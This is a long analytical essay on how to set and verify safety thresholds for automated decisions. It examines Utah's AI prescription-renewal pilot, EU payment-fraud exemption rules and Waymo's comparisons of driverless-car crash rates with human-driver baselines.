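Urgent-care patients bring a new complaint, and quite different diagnoses can lead to similar advice. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the visits, leaving about 95 mismatches. Only four treatment plans failed to align, so the plans aligned in at least 91 of the visits where the diagnoses differed. Different assessments are less likely to lead to the same safe decision in a prescription renewal, where continuing a blood-pressure drug can depend on last month's kidney test.

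The 99.2% also covers all 500 visits, whereas the 91% covers only requests that the agent wanted to renew. If its referrals are included, physicians agreed with the agent on about 85% of requests (655 plus 193 out of 1,000). The reviewers in Utah also had to authorise a real prescription, which may have made them more willing to ask for a lab result than someone comparing two written plans.

The urgent-care study is therefore weak evidence about renewals. It could support a claim that the AI gives sensible advice on minor illness, but the agreement doesn't cover that service.

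### What a clean record would prove

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error, the rule of three supports a serious-error rate below about 1.2%. After 1,250 renewals with no serious error, that upper limit falls to about 0.24%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. At 20,000 renewals a year, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious errors, and 0.24% would mean 48. The true numbers could be far lower, but physicians would have to review more renewals to establish that.

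These limits assume that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 80%, 250 clean reviews support a limit of 1.5%. The lower limit also assumes that the agent and the mix of drugs stay the same through both phases.

The risk to patients changes between phases even if the agent stays the same. If physicians stop 80% of serious errors before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, removing that check would let five times as many reach patients, ignoring any that pharmacists catch. Prompt review in phase two may still limit the harm, because a physician can call the patient after only a few doses.

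Sampling in phase three offers much less protection. If the agent handles 20,000 renewals a year and makes a serious error in 0.1% of them, it makes 20 serious errors a year, and a 10% sample would include about two. Reviewing the sample may be enough to estimate how the agent performs overall, but it does not protect the patients affected by the other 18 errors.

### Drugs that need a stricter limit

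Wrongly renewing an allergy tablet counts the same in the agreement rate as wrongly renewing a blood thinner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, proposed extra rules for particular drugs.

| Drug | Main concern | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Danger to heart rhythm | Remove from the list |
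| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Bleeding | Screening questions before each refill, current lab results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Effects on blood sugar, bones and adrenal glands | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
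| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Disturbed salt levels | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90 |

The Office has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital. Its memo makes no changes for some similar drugs. Ticagrelor, which also reduces clotting, and the diuretics furosemide and torsemide are on the original list without a special rule.

Part of the memo's case for the list is that it excludes drugs needing routine lab monitoring. But according to the memo, kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins, and both are on the list. The memo also requires lab results for the clotting drugs and chlorthalidone. The list is safer than one with no exclusions, but it still contains drugs whose renewal can depend on a test the agent hasn't seen.

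Testing alone can't practically show that the agent meets a much stricter error limit for drugs such as apixaban. Suppose a wrong renewal of apixaban is 100 times as likely to cause serious harm as a wrong renewal of an allergy tablet. If a 1.2% error rate is tolerable for the tablet, the limit for apixaban should be 0.012%, which would take about 25,000 renewals without an error to support. Screening questions and compulsory visits are a more practical way to reduce the risk.

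The drug list puts aspirin and apixaban in the same class. If the medication groups follow these classes, the agent could complete its 250 renewals mostly on aspirin and then start renewing apixaban without prior review. Requiring 250 renewals for each high-risk drug would prevent this, though 250 is still a small number.

A stricter limit should also cover wrongful refusals. A patient who misses a blood thinner may be in more danger than one who gets another month's supply without a recent blood test. The American College of Physicians (2026), a body of 163,000 internists and medical students, warns that inappropriately continuing or interrupting treatment can cause serious harm. An agent that refuses every doubtful case is safe only if a physician takes over those cases quickly.

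### The objections and the state's reply

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

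The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the programme already met the standard of care. Officials added that medical specialists had examined the proposal before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. This is a reasonable argument against stopping phase one, but it doesn't justify phase two, in which a physician no longer reviews every renewal.

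The state also invited the board to examine agreement and escalation rates. In June, the American College of Physicians wrote that agreement rates alone do not show that the agent is safe to work independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the agent misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

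The College is right about agreement rates, mainly because physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the agent had gathered. Suppose a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies dispensed, but it won't reliably show the diagnosis. The agent recommends the renewal, the physician agrees, and the agreement rate goes up even though both have missed the problem.

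Access to the patient's full medical record would reduce this risk. The Office considered requiring it but chose to have Doctronic recommend it, and to record the reason when a patient declines. A requirement would have excluded some of the people the pilot is meant to help. By one estimate in the memo, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider.

Reviewers may also defer to the agent, a tendency the College calls automation bias. Doctronic could test for this by having some physicians decide before they see the agent's recommendation. To find out what the agent fails to ask, Doctronic could use trained actors, each playing a patient with a relevant condition that the pharmacy record doesn't show. Neither test would require a patient to take a wrongly renewed drug.

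Adverse-event reports are a useful check on agreement rates, but the pilot may not collect many. After about three months, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. However, the original prescriber gets no alert when Doctronic renews a drug, as Pavelle confirmed to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). A doctor who sees a patient with a side effect may not know that an AI agent renewed the prescription.

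The College also wanted clear lines of responsibility. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for renewals. If the company has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a stronger reason to keep the agent cautious.

### The missing baselines

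Whether 91% agreement is good depends on how often two physicians agree about the same renewal. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's undated slides for the medical board, claims that reviewers agree with the agent as often as with each other, but gives no figures. If two physicians also agree on 91% of cases, the agent may be about as consistent with them as a colleague would be. If they agree on 98%, reviewers disagree with the agent more than four times as often as with each other. To measure this, two physicians would need to judge the same random sample of renewals separately, without seeing the agent's decision.

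The harm from ordinary renewals is just as uncertain. The Office points out that a covering clinician in many practices approves refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may also dispense some emergency refills using pharmacy records alone. Requiring full records from Doctronic would therefore hold it to a standard that some existing services don't meet. The Office concedes, however, that those services have other safeguards, such as a pharmacist who knows the patient, and that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. The comparison shows that the existing process is imperfect but doesn't provide an error rate for the agent to match.

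In a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, Doctronic's founders argue that the proper baseline is patients who go without medication because they can't get a timely renewal. They cite an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year from not taking medication as prescribed.

That estimate covers far more than late renewals, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which would come to 37,500 deaths. But he includes people who can't afford the drug, and an easier renewal can't solve that. No one knows how many of Doctronic's users would otherwise have missed doses, since some could have called their doctor.

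The pilot could provide part of the answer. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state promised to track adherence and publish its findings. Surescripts records could show how long patients went without a drug before and after they started using the service, compared with similar patients who didn't use it. But the Office has scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases, so it may have to decide whether to remove physician review before it knows how much good the service does.

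### Newer pilots with numerical thresholds

In July, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement's 12-month term ended in October. The Office's FAQ describes any continuation as a new decision. It doesn't mention a continuation, or any medication group reaching phase two. The Office had started an independent review by May, but the FAQ includes no findings from it.

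Utah has approved other clinical agents. Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric drugs, and physicians review the first 250 requests. It hands the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October, the state announced outside evaluators and three more pilots, which cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

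The acne and physical-therapy agents can recommend new treatment, so the Office supervises them more strictly. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Physicians can switch to reviewing decisions afterwards only after they and the agent have agreed in at least 95% of cases and the agent has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the agent to block the request or hand it over. A severe adverse event puts every decision back under physician review.

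These rules are a clear improvement because they make it clear when an agent has failed. Doctronic's agent would fail the 95% threshold if only the first reviewer's verdict counted (91%) and pass if either reviewer's approval was enough (97%), so the state needs to choose the counting method in advance. It also needs to count how many cases contained a hard stop. If 5% of 300 patients have one, the agent is tested on only 15 such cases, and catching all of them would suggest only that its miss rate is below about 18%. Adding simulated patients with hard stops would provide more evidence without waiting for more real ones.

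The state is also considering a permanent law. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes draft language that the Office posted on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, a review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before the patient received it. Doctronic's first phase appears to meet that definition if reviewers actually examine each case. Its later phases would not, although each renewal would still carry a physician's name.

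## European payment rules that tie automation to a firm's own fraud rate

Utah's newer pilots return every decision to physician review after a severe adverse event. European payment law has had a similar rule since September 2019. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank or other payment provider may let software replace a security step only while the provider's own fraud rate stays below a fixed limit. The rule is a working example of a threshold that limits how much a firm may automate, although the European Commission did not write it for AI agents.

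When a customer pays online, the provider normally has to apply strong customer authentication. This means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. Under the "transaction risk analysis" exemption, the provider may skip this step if all of these conditions hold:

- Its fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than a reference rate.
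- The payment is no larger than the amount that goes with that reference rate.
- An automated check, run as the customer pays, finds none of six warning signs. These include unusual spending, malware, a known fraud pattern and an abnormal location.

The provider also has to give each payment a risk score, so a payment qualifies for the exemption only if it looks low-risk and the provider has a good fraud record.

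### The reference rates

The regulation's annex has separate rates for card payments and credit transfers. The loss columns below multiply the largest payment by the reference rate.

| Largest payment | Card reference rate | Implied loss per card payment | Transfer reference rate | Implied loss per transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents | 0.015% | 1.5 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents | 0.01% | 2.5 cents |
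| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents | 0.005% | 2.5 cents |

Between €100 and €250, the card rates roughly follow the harm formula. The payment is 2.5 times as large, the permitted rate falls by slightly more than half, and the implied loss hardly changes. At €500 the rule is much stricter, because the payment doubles while the permitted rate falls to a sixth. The annex contains no derivation for this drop. Above €500, the exemption isn't available.

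The implied losses are only a guide, because a provider's fraud rate covers its online payments of every size. If fraudsters prefer larger purchases, a provider with an overall rate of 0.06% could lose, on average, far more than 15 cents per €250 payment.

### Calculating and auditing the fraud rate

The provider calculates its rate over a rolling period of 90 days:

*fraud rate = value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments ÷ value of all remote payments of the same type*

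A provider with €100 million of remote card payments and €56,000 of fraud has a rate of 0.056%. It may use the exemption up to €250 but not up to €500.

Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money, so a provider can't lower its rate by recovering more. The rate measures the value of fraud, not the number of victims, so one fraud of €5,000 counts as much as 100 frauds of €50.

An auditor must examine the provider's method, risk model and reported fraud rates at least once a year. The auditor may work for the provider but must be operationally independent. An external auditor must carry out the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that, or more often if the national regulator asks.

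Providers had no trial period in which to build a record. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for the Commission, confirmed that a provider could use the exemption on the first day only if its fraud rate was low enough on that day. A firm copying this approach for an AI agent would have to collect performance data before giving the agent any freedom.

### Losing the exemption and earning it back

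A provider must report to its regulator as soon as its fraud rate exceeds a reference rate, and describe how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above the reference rate for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments in that size range. It can resume after one quarter at or below the reference rate, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence. The table below shows a year for an invented provider.

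| Quarter | Card fraud rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | It uses the exemption up to €250 |
| 2 | 0.07% | It reports the breach and its plan, but keeps the €250 limit |
| 3 | 0.08% | After a second quarter above 0.06%, its limit drops to €100 |
| 4 | 0.055% | It may return to €250 after giving notice and evidence |

The provider cannot change the reference rates. The regulation required the EBA to review them by March 2021 and propose changes to the Commission if appropriate, and the consolidated text of September 2023 still contains the original figures. Two bad quarters in a row therefore restrict what the provider may do without changing the standard. This protects against baseline drift, because the provider has to meet the same figure each quarter. By contrast, Microsoft's guidance does not prevent a team from lowering its threshold after a disappointing score.

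Removing one size range at a time also gives regulators a penalty they can realistically enforce, such as lowering a provider's limit from €250 to €100. If they could only allow or forbid automation, they might hesitate to forbid it over a small breach, since that would disrupt every customer.

A company could use the same design for its refund agent. Suppose it tolerates errors on 0.5% of refunds up to $20, 0.1% of those up to $100 and 0.02% of those up to $500, and measures the error rate of each group separately. The average loss could not exceed 10 cents a refund in any group, so errors on 100,000 refunds would cost at most $10,000, whatever the mix of sizes. The agent could begin with small refunds, because it takes about 600 tests without a failure to support the 0.5% limit and about 15,000 to support the 0.02% limit. But its record on small refunds wouldn't by itself justify larger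 ones, since those may involve harder disputes.

### A slow and noisy measure

The fraud rate covers the past 90 days, and a provider can exceed the limit for two quarters before it has to stop. In that time, a provider with €100 million of card payments a quarter and a fraud rate of 0.12% would let through €240,000 of fraud, twice what the 0.06% limit allows. The duty to report the first breach and the checks on each payment help. But a quarterly rate can't stop a sudden fault like Knight Capital's, so a fast-acting agent also needs a limit that takes effect immediately.

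The two-quarter rule also has a gap. A provider whose rate alternates between 0.09% and 0.05% averages 0.07% but never exceeds 0.06% twice in a row, so the rule never requires it to give up the exemption. It must still report every second quarter, and a regulator would presumably notice the pattern.

A small provider's measured fraud rate depends heavily on chance. If a provider handles €10 million of card payments a quarter, a reference rate of 0.01% allows €1,000 of fraud, so a third fraud of €500 would put it over the limit. A reference rate of 0.06% allows €6,000, or 24 frauds of €250. If the provider's underlying rate is 0.07%, it should expect 28 such frauds, but it has about a one in four chance of having 24 or fewer and appearing to comply. One good quarter is therefore weak evidence that a small provider has fixed its problem.

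### Authenticated payments in the denominator

The rule's most serious weakness, at least as a model for AI agents, is that its fraud rate combines payments that customers authenticated with payments that only the software checked. Suppose a provider handles €100 million in card payments. Customers authenticate €80 million, of which 0.02% (€16,000) is fraudulent, and the software alone approves the other €20 million, of which 0.2% (€40,000) is fraudulent. The overall rate is 0.056%, so the provider qualifies for the €250 limit, even though the fraud rate on the payments that only the software checked is more than three times the reference rate for that limit.

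Because the overall rate combines software-approved and authenticated payments, a provider can also regain the exemption without improving its software. Suppose fraud on the software-approved payments rises to 0.3%. The overall rate reaches 0.076%, and after two quarters the provider has to authenticate payments between €100 and €250 again. If those make up half of the €20 million that the software had approved, and authentication cuts fraud on them to 0.02%, the overall rate falls to 0.048%, which is low enough for the provider to have its €250 limit back.

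An advantage of using an overall rate is that a provider can't keep the exemption just because its software works well while fraudsters are getting past its authentication step. It would be better to require low enough fraud rates for both authenticated payments and payments made under the exemption. Providers already have to record fraud separately for authenticated payments and for each exemption, at least quarterly, and show regulators the figures on request, but these separate rates don't decide whether a provider keeps the exemption.

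A company that pools an agent's unsupervised work with work that staff have checked would have the same problem. It should calculate the failure rate of the unsupervised work alone. After the company stops an agent from acting alone, it could have the agent keep recording what it would have done while staff make the decisions. The company could then compare those records with the staff's decisions before letting the agent act alone again.

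### Fraud that moves elsewhere

A provider's card fraud rate can also fall because fraud has moved to another type of payment. Criminals who find online card payments too well defended may phone customers, pose as their bank and talk them into making a transfer. Suppose a provider has €80,000 of fraud on €100 million of card payments, and €40,000 of that fraud shifts to transfers in this way. Its card fraud rate falls from 0.08% to 0.04% and it gains the €250 limit, although customers lose as much as before. The provider's separate fraud rate for transfers may reveal the shift, but not if the criminals move to another bank's customers.

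A card payment usually involves two providers, the customer's bank and the shop's. The European Banking Authority confirmed in a published answer to a question that only the provider applying the exemption needs a fraud rate below the reference rate. A practical reason, given in the question's background note, is that the customer's bank isn't expected to know the fraud rate of the shop's provider. As a result, a shop's provider with a rate of 0.05% can use the exemption for a customer whose own bank has a rate of 0.2%. Companies will face a similar problem when one firm's agent deals with another's, because a good record on one side doesn't show that the whole transaction is safe.

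### What the new Payment Services Regulation would change

A new EU Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The current rules would stand until 21 months after the regulation enters into force.

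The agreed text, published as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still allows for an exemption based on fraud risk. The EBA must draft new technical standards setting out the details within a year of the regulation entering into force, and the Commission then adopts them. The standards must cover what counts as a low-risk payment, how to calculate fraud rates, how to divide them between the customer's provider and the shop's, and what providers must report and have audited. The EBA could therefore fix several of the weaknesses above. It could also propose different reference rates, so a firm can't assume that 0.13%, 0.06% and 0.01% will stay the same.

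Other parts of the text give providers more reason to stop fraud before it happens. The customer's provider has to run its monitoring before it carries out a payment, and the recipient's provider has to do so before it releases the money. If the customer's provider can't show that both did this, it has to refund the payment, unless the customer acted fraudulently. A provider with a low quarterly fraud rate would therefore still pay for skipping a check on a single payment.

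Banks would also have to refund consumers tricked by someone posing as their bank, if the consumers promptly report the fraud to the bank and the police. A bank could refuse only if it had good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. Banks would therefore bear the losses from some of the fraud that moves from cards to phone calls. The rule wouldn't cover scams in which someone poses as a relative or a courier, as The Portugal Brief points out.

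Stricter monitoring can also block honest customers, a harm the 2018 fraud rate doesn't measure. The Council of the European Union's text addresses this harm through procedural rules, under which an unusual payment is not automatically suspicious and a provider that refuses one must give the reason and explain how the customer can challenge the decision.

### Payments started by AI agents

The new regulation's articles on security, fraud monitoring and authentication don't mention AI agents either, so it's unclear how they would apply to an agent that shops for a customer. Customers must authenticate when they place an electronic payment order. They don't have to when a shop collects a payment without their involvement, although they must authenticate when they agree to such collections online through a payment provider. An agent's weekly €80 grocery order might therefore need the customer's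 fingerprint every week or only once, depending on whether the law treats the agent or the shop as having started the payment.

The risk checks were also designed around people. An agent running in a distant data centre could look like a customer with an unfamiliar device or in an abnormal location, either of which rules out the exemption under the 2018 regulation. A provider that relaxed those checks for agents might also let through criminals who imitate agents.

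Even a perfect fraud rate would not capture many of the mistakes an agent can make. If a customer asks for a refundable train ticket and the agent buys a non-refundable one for €200, the customer has lost money, but the payment may well count as neither unauthorised nor fraudulent. A provider could raise an agent's spending limit each quarter because of its fraud record while the agent kept buying the wrong things, so wrong purchases need their own metric and limit.

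Customers could limit spending on each payment method, either per payment or over a period, so someone could give an agent its own card with a low limit. Raising the limit online would require authentication, and by default the higher limit would take effect only after four hours.

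## Choosing the human baseline for driverless cars

European payment rules hold every firm to a fixed rate, but people usually judge driverless cars by whether they crash less than human drivers do. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, have measured human crash rates in great detail. The result of the comparison still depends on which drivers, streets and crashes they count.

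### Turning police reports into a crash rate

A human crash rate is the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes divided by the miles people drove. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) take the crashes from state and federal databases and the mileage from government traffic estimates. To match Waymo's service at the time, they include only passenger vehicles on surface streets and calculate separate rates for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

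To be comparable with a driverless fleet's crash rate, a human baseline has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the fleet's rate counts each of its cars that crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo warns against comparing a fleet's rate with the lower figure, which would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look almost 1.8 times as dangerous.

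People also leave many crashes unreported, while US rules have required Waymo to report even trivial contact. Scanlon and colleagues correct for this with two estimates. In the first, 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of non-fatal injury crashes go unreported to police. In the second, which draws on cars fitted with recording equipment, 84% of property-damage crashes go unreported. For every 100 property-damage crashes in police files, the first estimate implies 250 actual crashes and the second 625, so any comparison that includes minor property damage depends heavily on which estimate is used.

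Injury crashes need a smaller correction, from 100 to about 147. With this correction, Waymo's latest figures show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and without it they would show about 74% fewer.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) avoid the correction. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. They read the written account of each driverless crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that test, even with doubtful cases included. The method relies on judgment, and they consider it unsustainable as fleets grow.

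### Matching the streets and the hours

Taxis go where passengers are, which often means busy streets late at night. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all Waymo employees, ask how often human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places as the fleet. They divide each city into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and weight the human rate in each cell by the fleet's miles there:

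*matched human rate = sum over all cells of (fleet miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) ÷ total fleet miles*

The same method works for hours of the day. In the San Francisco data below, a relative crash rate of 1.25 means people crash 25% more often per mile in that period than on average.

| Time of day | Waymo's miles | Human miles | Relative human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3am to 6am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
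| 6am to 9am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9am to 3:30pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30pm to 6:30pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30pm to 3am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the last column by human miles gives 1.00, as it should. Weighting it by Waymo's miles gives about 1.08, close to the 1.07 that Chen and colleagues report. If people drove at the same hours as Waymo's cars, they would therefore crash 7% or 8% more often than they do now.

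Location makes a bigger difference. In San Francisco, matching the human baseline to the streets Waymo drives on raises it from 5.86 to 8.08 crashed vehicles per million miles. The table below compares four human baselines with the rate of 1.56 that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo in the city.

| Human baseline | Crashed vehicles per million miles | How far Waymo's 1.56 falls below it |
|---|---|---|
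| National average, all roads | 3.3 | 53% |
| San Francisco urban area, without freeways | 2.40 | 35% |
| San Francisco county, surface streets | 5.86 | 73% |
| San Francisco county, matched to Waymo's streets | 8.08 | 81% |

The years and counting rules differ between rows, so the percentages are rough. The second row, which Teoh and colleagues use, has the lowest rate, probably because a whole urban area includes quiet suburbs. Waymo beats all four baselines, but a less safe fleet might not. A fleet with 5 crashed vehicles per million miles would be 52% worse than the national average but 38% better than people driving on the same streets. The comparison with people on the same streets is fairer, because using the national average would penalise the fleet for working in a difficult city.

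Matching can also make the baseline stricter. Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer crashes than the rest of the city, so the matched human crash rate was below the county average. Comparing those miles with the whole county would have made Waymo look safer than it was.

But a fair comparison can still set a lax threshold. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A rule of "no worse than local drivers" would allow the same car a fatal-crash rate 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. An absolute cap on deaths per mile, applied in every city, would prevent that.

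### What the comparisons have found

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is the most closely matched study. It adjusts for place, hour and day of the week together, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, and has passed peer review. Waymo's running comparison covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 but adjusts only for place.

| Type of crash | Reduction over 127 million miles | 95% confidence interval | Reduction over 271.3 million miles |
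|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% | 77% to 88% | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% | 80% to 93% | 82% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78% to 100% | 95% |

In the study of 127 million miles, matching raised the human crash rate by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. Without matching, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 69% to 75%. Matching therefore affects the estimated size of the benefit, but not the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less.

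Up to June 2026, Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. The difference comes mostly from the human crash rates, which were 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates were similar, at 0.67 and 0.56, so the larger reduction in San Francisco doesn't mean that Waymo was much safer there.

The benefit also varies by type of crash. At the matched human rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the expected number was 169 and Waymo had 88, a reduction of only 48%. The car behind is often to blame. In the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, another vehicle hit the Waymo car 13 times.

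Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo's rate of rear-end crashes is about half the human rate, but someone who saw only these shares might think it had a growing problem with them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types because that requires no mileage data, which most other operators don't publish. This can show where a fleet's crashes are concentrated, but not whether it crashes more or less often than people do.

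In an independent check, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below the human rate over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 3% above the human rate in Austin, based on only two crashes, and 19% above it for crashes with cyclists, based on only three. In Waymo's later and much larger data, the rate of injury crashes with cyclists was 86% below the human rate.

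Some of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people in the cars rather than from safer driving. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by a similar amount.

Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers on deaths alone. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, which would come to about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet half as dangerous would average three. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so three fatal crashes would not show that Waymo was safer. Waymo therefore counts deaths together with serious injuries.

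The serious-injury result also depends on few events. The 95% reduction reflects about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. These counts are enough to show a large overall benefit, but not to compare cities or software versions.

Simulation offers some indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results depend on how realistic the simulated road users are, and they cover only human drivers' past crashes, not new kinds that software might cause.

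### Average, attentive, or careful and competent

All these comparisons use the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being safer than humans "an unlivable standard", though better than nothing. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a driverless fleet "safe". They distinguish how people actually drive from how well a person could drive, and consider both worth measuring.

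The main argument for using the average driver as the baseline is that it shows how road safety changes when driverless cars replace ordinary traffic. Governments also already collect the data. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record. As with refunds, too strict a threshold can leave the work with people who do it worse. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

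That argument assumes driverless cars replace average driving. A passenger who would otherwise have ridden with a sober, experienced taxi driver could be less safe in a car that is only safer than the average driver. A comparison with taxi drivers would help, but Waymo says no public data covers both their crashes and their mileage.

A sober and attentive driver is a stricter baseline. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) aimed to model "a nominal safe driver", because beating drivers at their worst would prove little. Waymo now judges how well its software avoids collisions by comparing it with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo doesn't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

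An invented example shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose impaired drivers cover 2% of the miles and account for 20% of the injury crashes. Leaving them out would lower Waymo's human baseline from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 3.08. A fleet with a rate of 3.4 would then be 10% better than the average driver but 10% worse than the unimpaired one. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is well below both baselines. It would be worse than the rate for attentive drivers only if they crashed less than a fifth as often as the average driver.

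The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer overall through their use. The first standard comes from British traffic law, which already judges human motorists by what a competent and careful driver would have done. The second aim resembles the comparison with average drivers.

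"Careful and competent" therefore describes conduct, and is hard to turn into a number of crashes per mile, but an investigator can apply it to a single event. If a child runs out from behind a parked car near a school, investigators can use a model of an attentive driver to estimate whether a person would have braked in time once the child appeared. But a careful driver might already have been going more slowly because it was drop-off time. A driverless car that reacts faster than any human can therefore still fall short of the standard if it was going too fast before the child appeared.

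The average-driver rate is good for deciding whether a fleet benefits the public, but the careful-and-competent standard is better for judging whether a particular manoeuvre was acceptable. A regulator that used only the average could excuse reckless behaviour because the fleet's overall crash rate was low. If it judged only individual manoeuvres, it might never notice that a fleet crashes more often than the drivers it replaces, if each crash looks excusable.

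### Why a low crash rate isn't enough for release

Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before release, by checking each new version of the software against its acceptance criteria. The criteria cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. The top-level claim in Waymo's safety case is an "absence of unreasonable risk", which the company breaks down into possible hazards, each with its own criteria and evidence. Waymo uses the crash comparison only afterwards, to check whether this process worked.

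Staged emergencies are one source of evidence. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues) describes tests in which another road user creates a conflict that requires an urgent manoeuvre. Such tests can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt, though no set of scenarios can cover everything that happens on a road.

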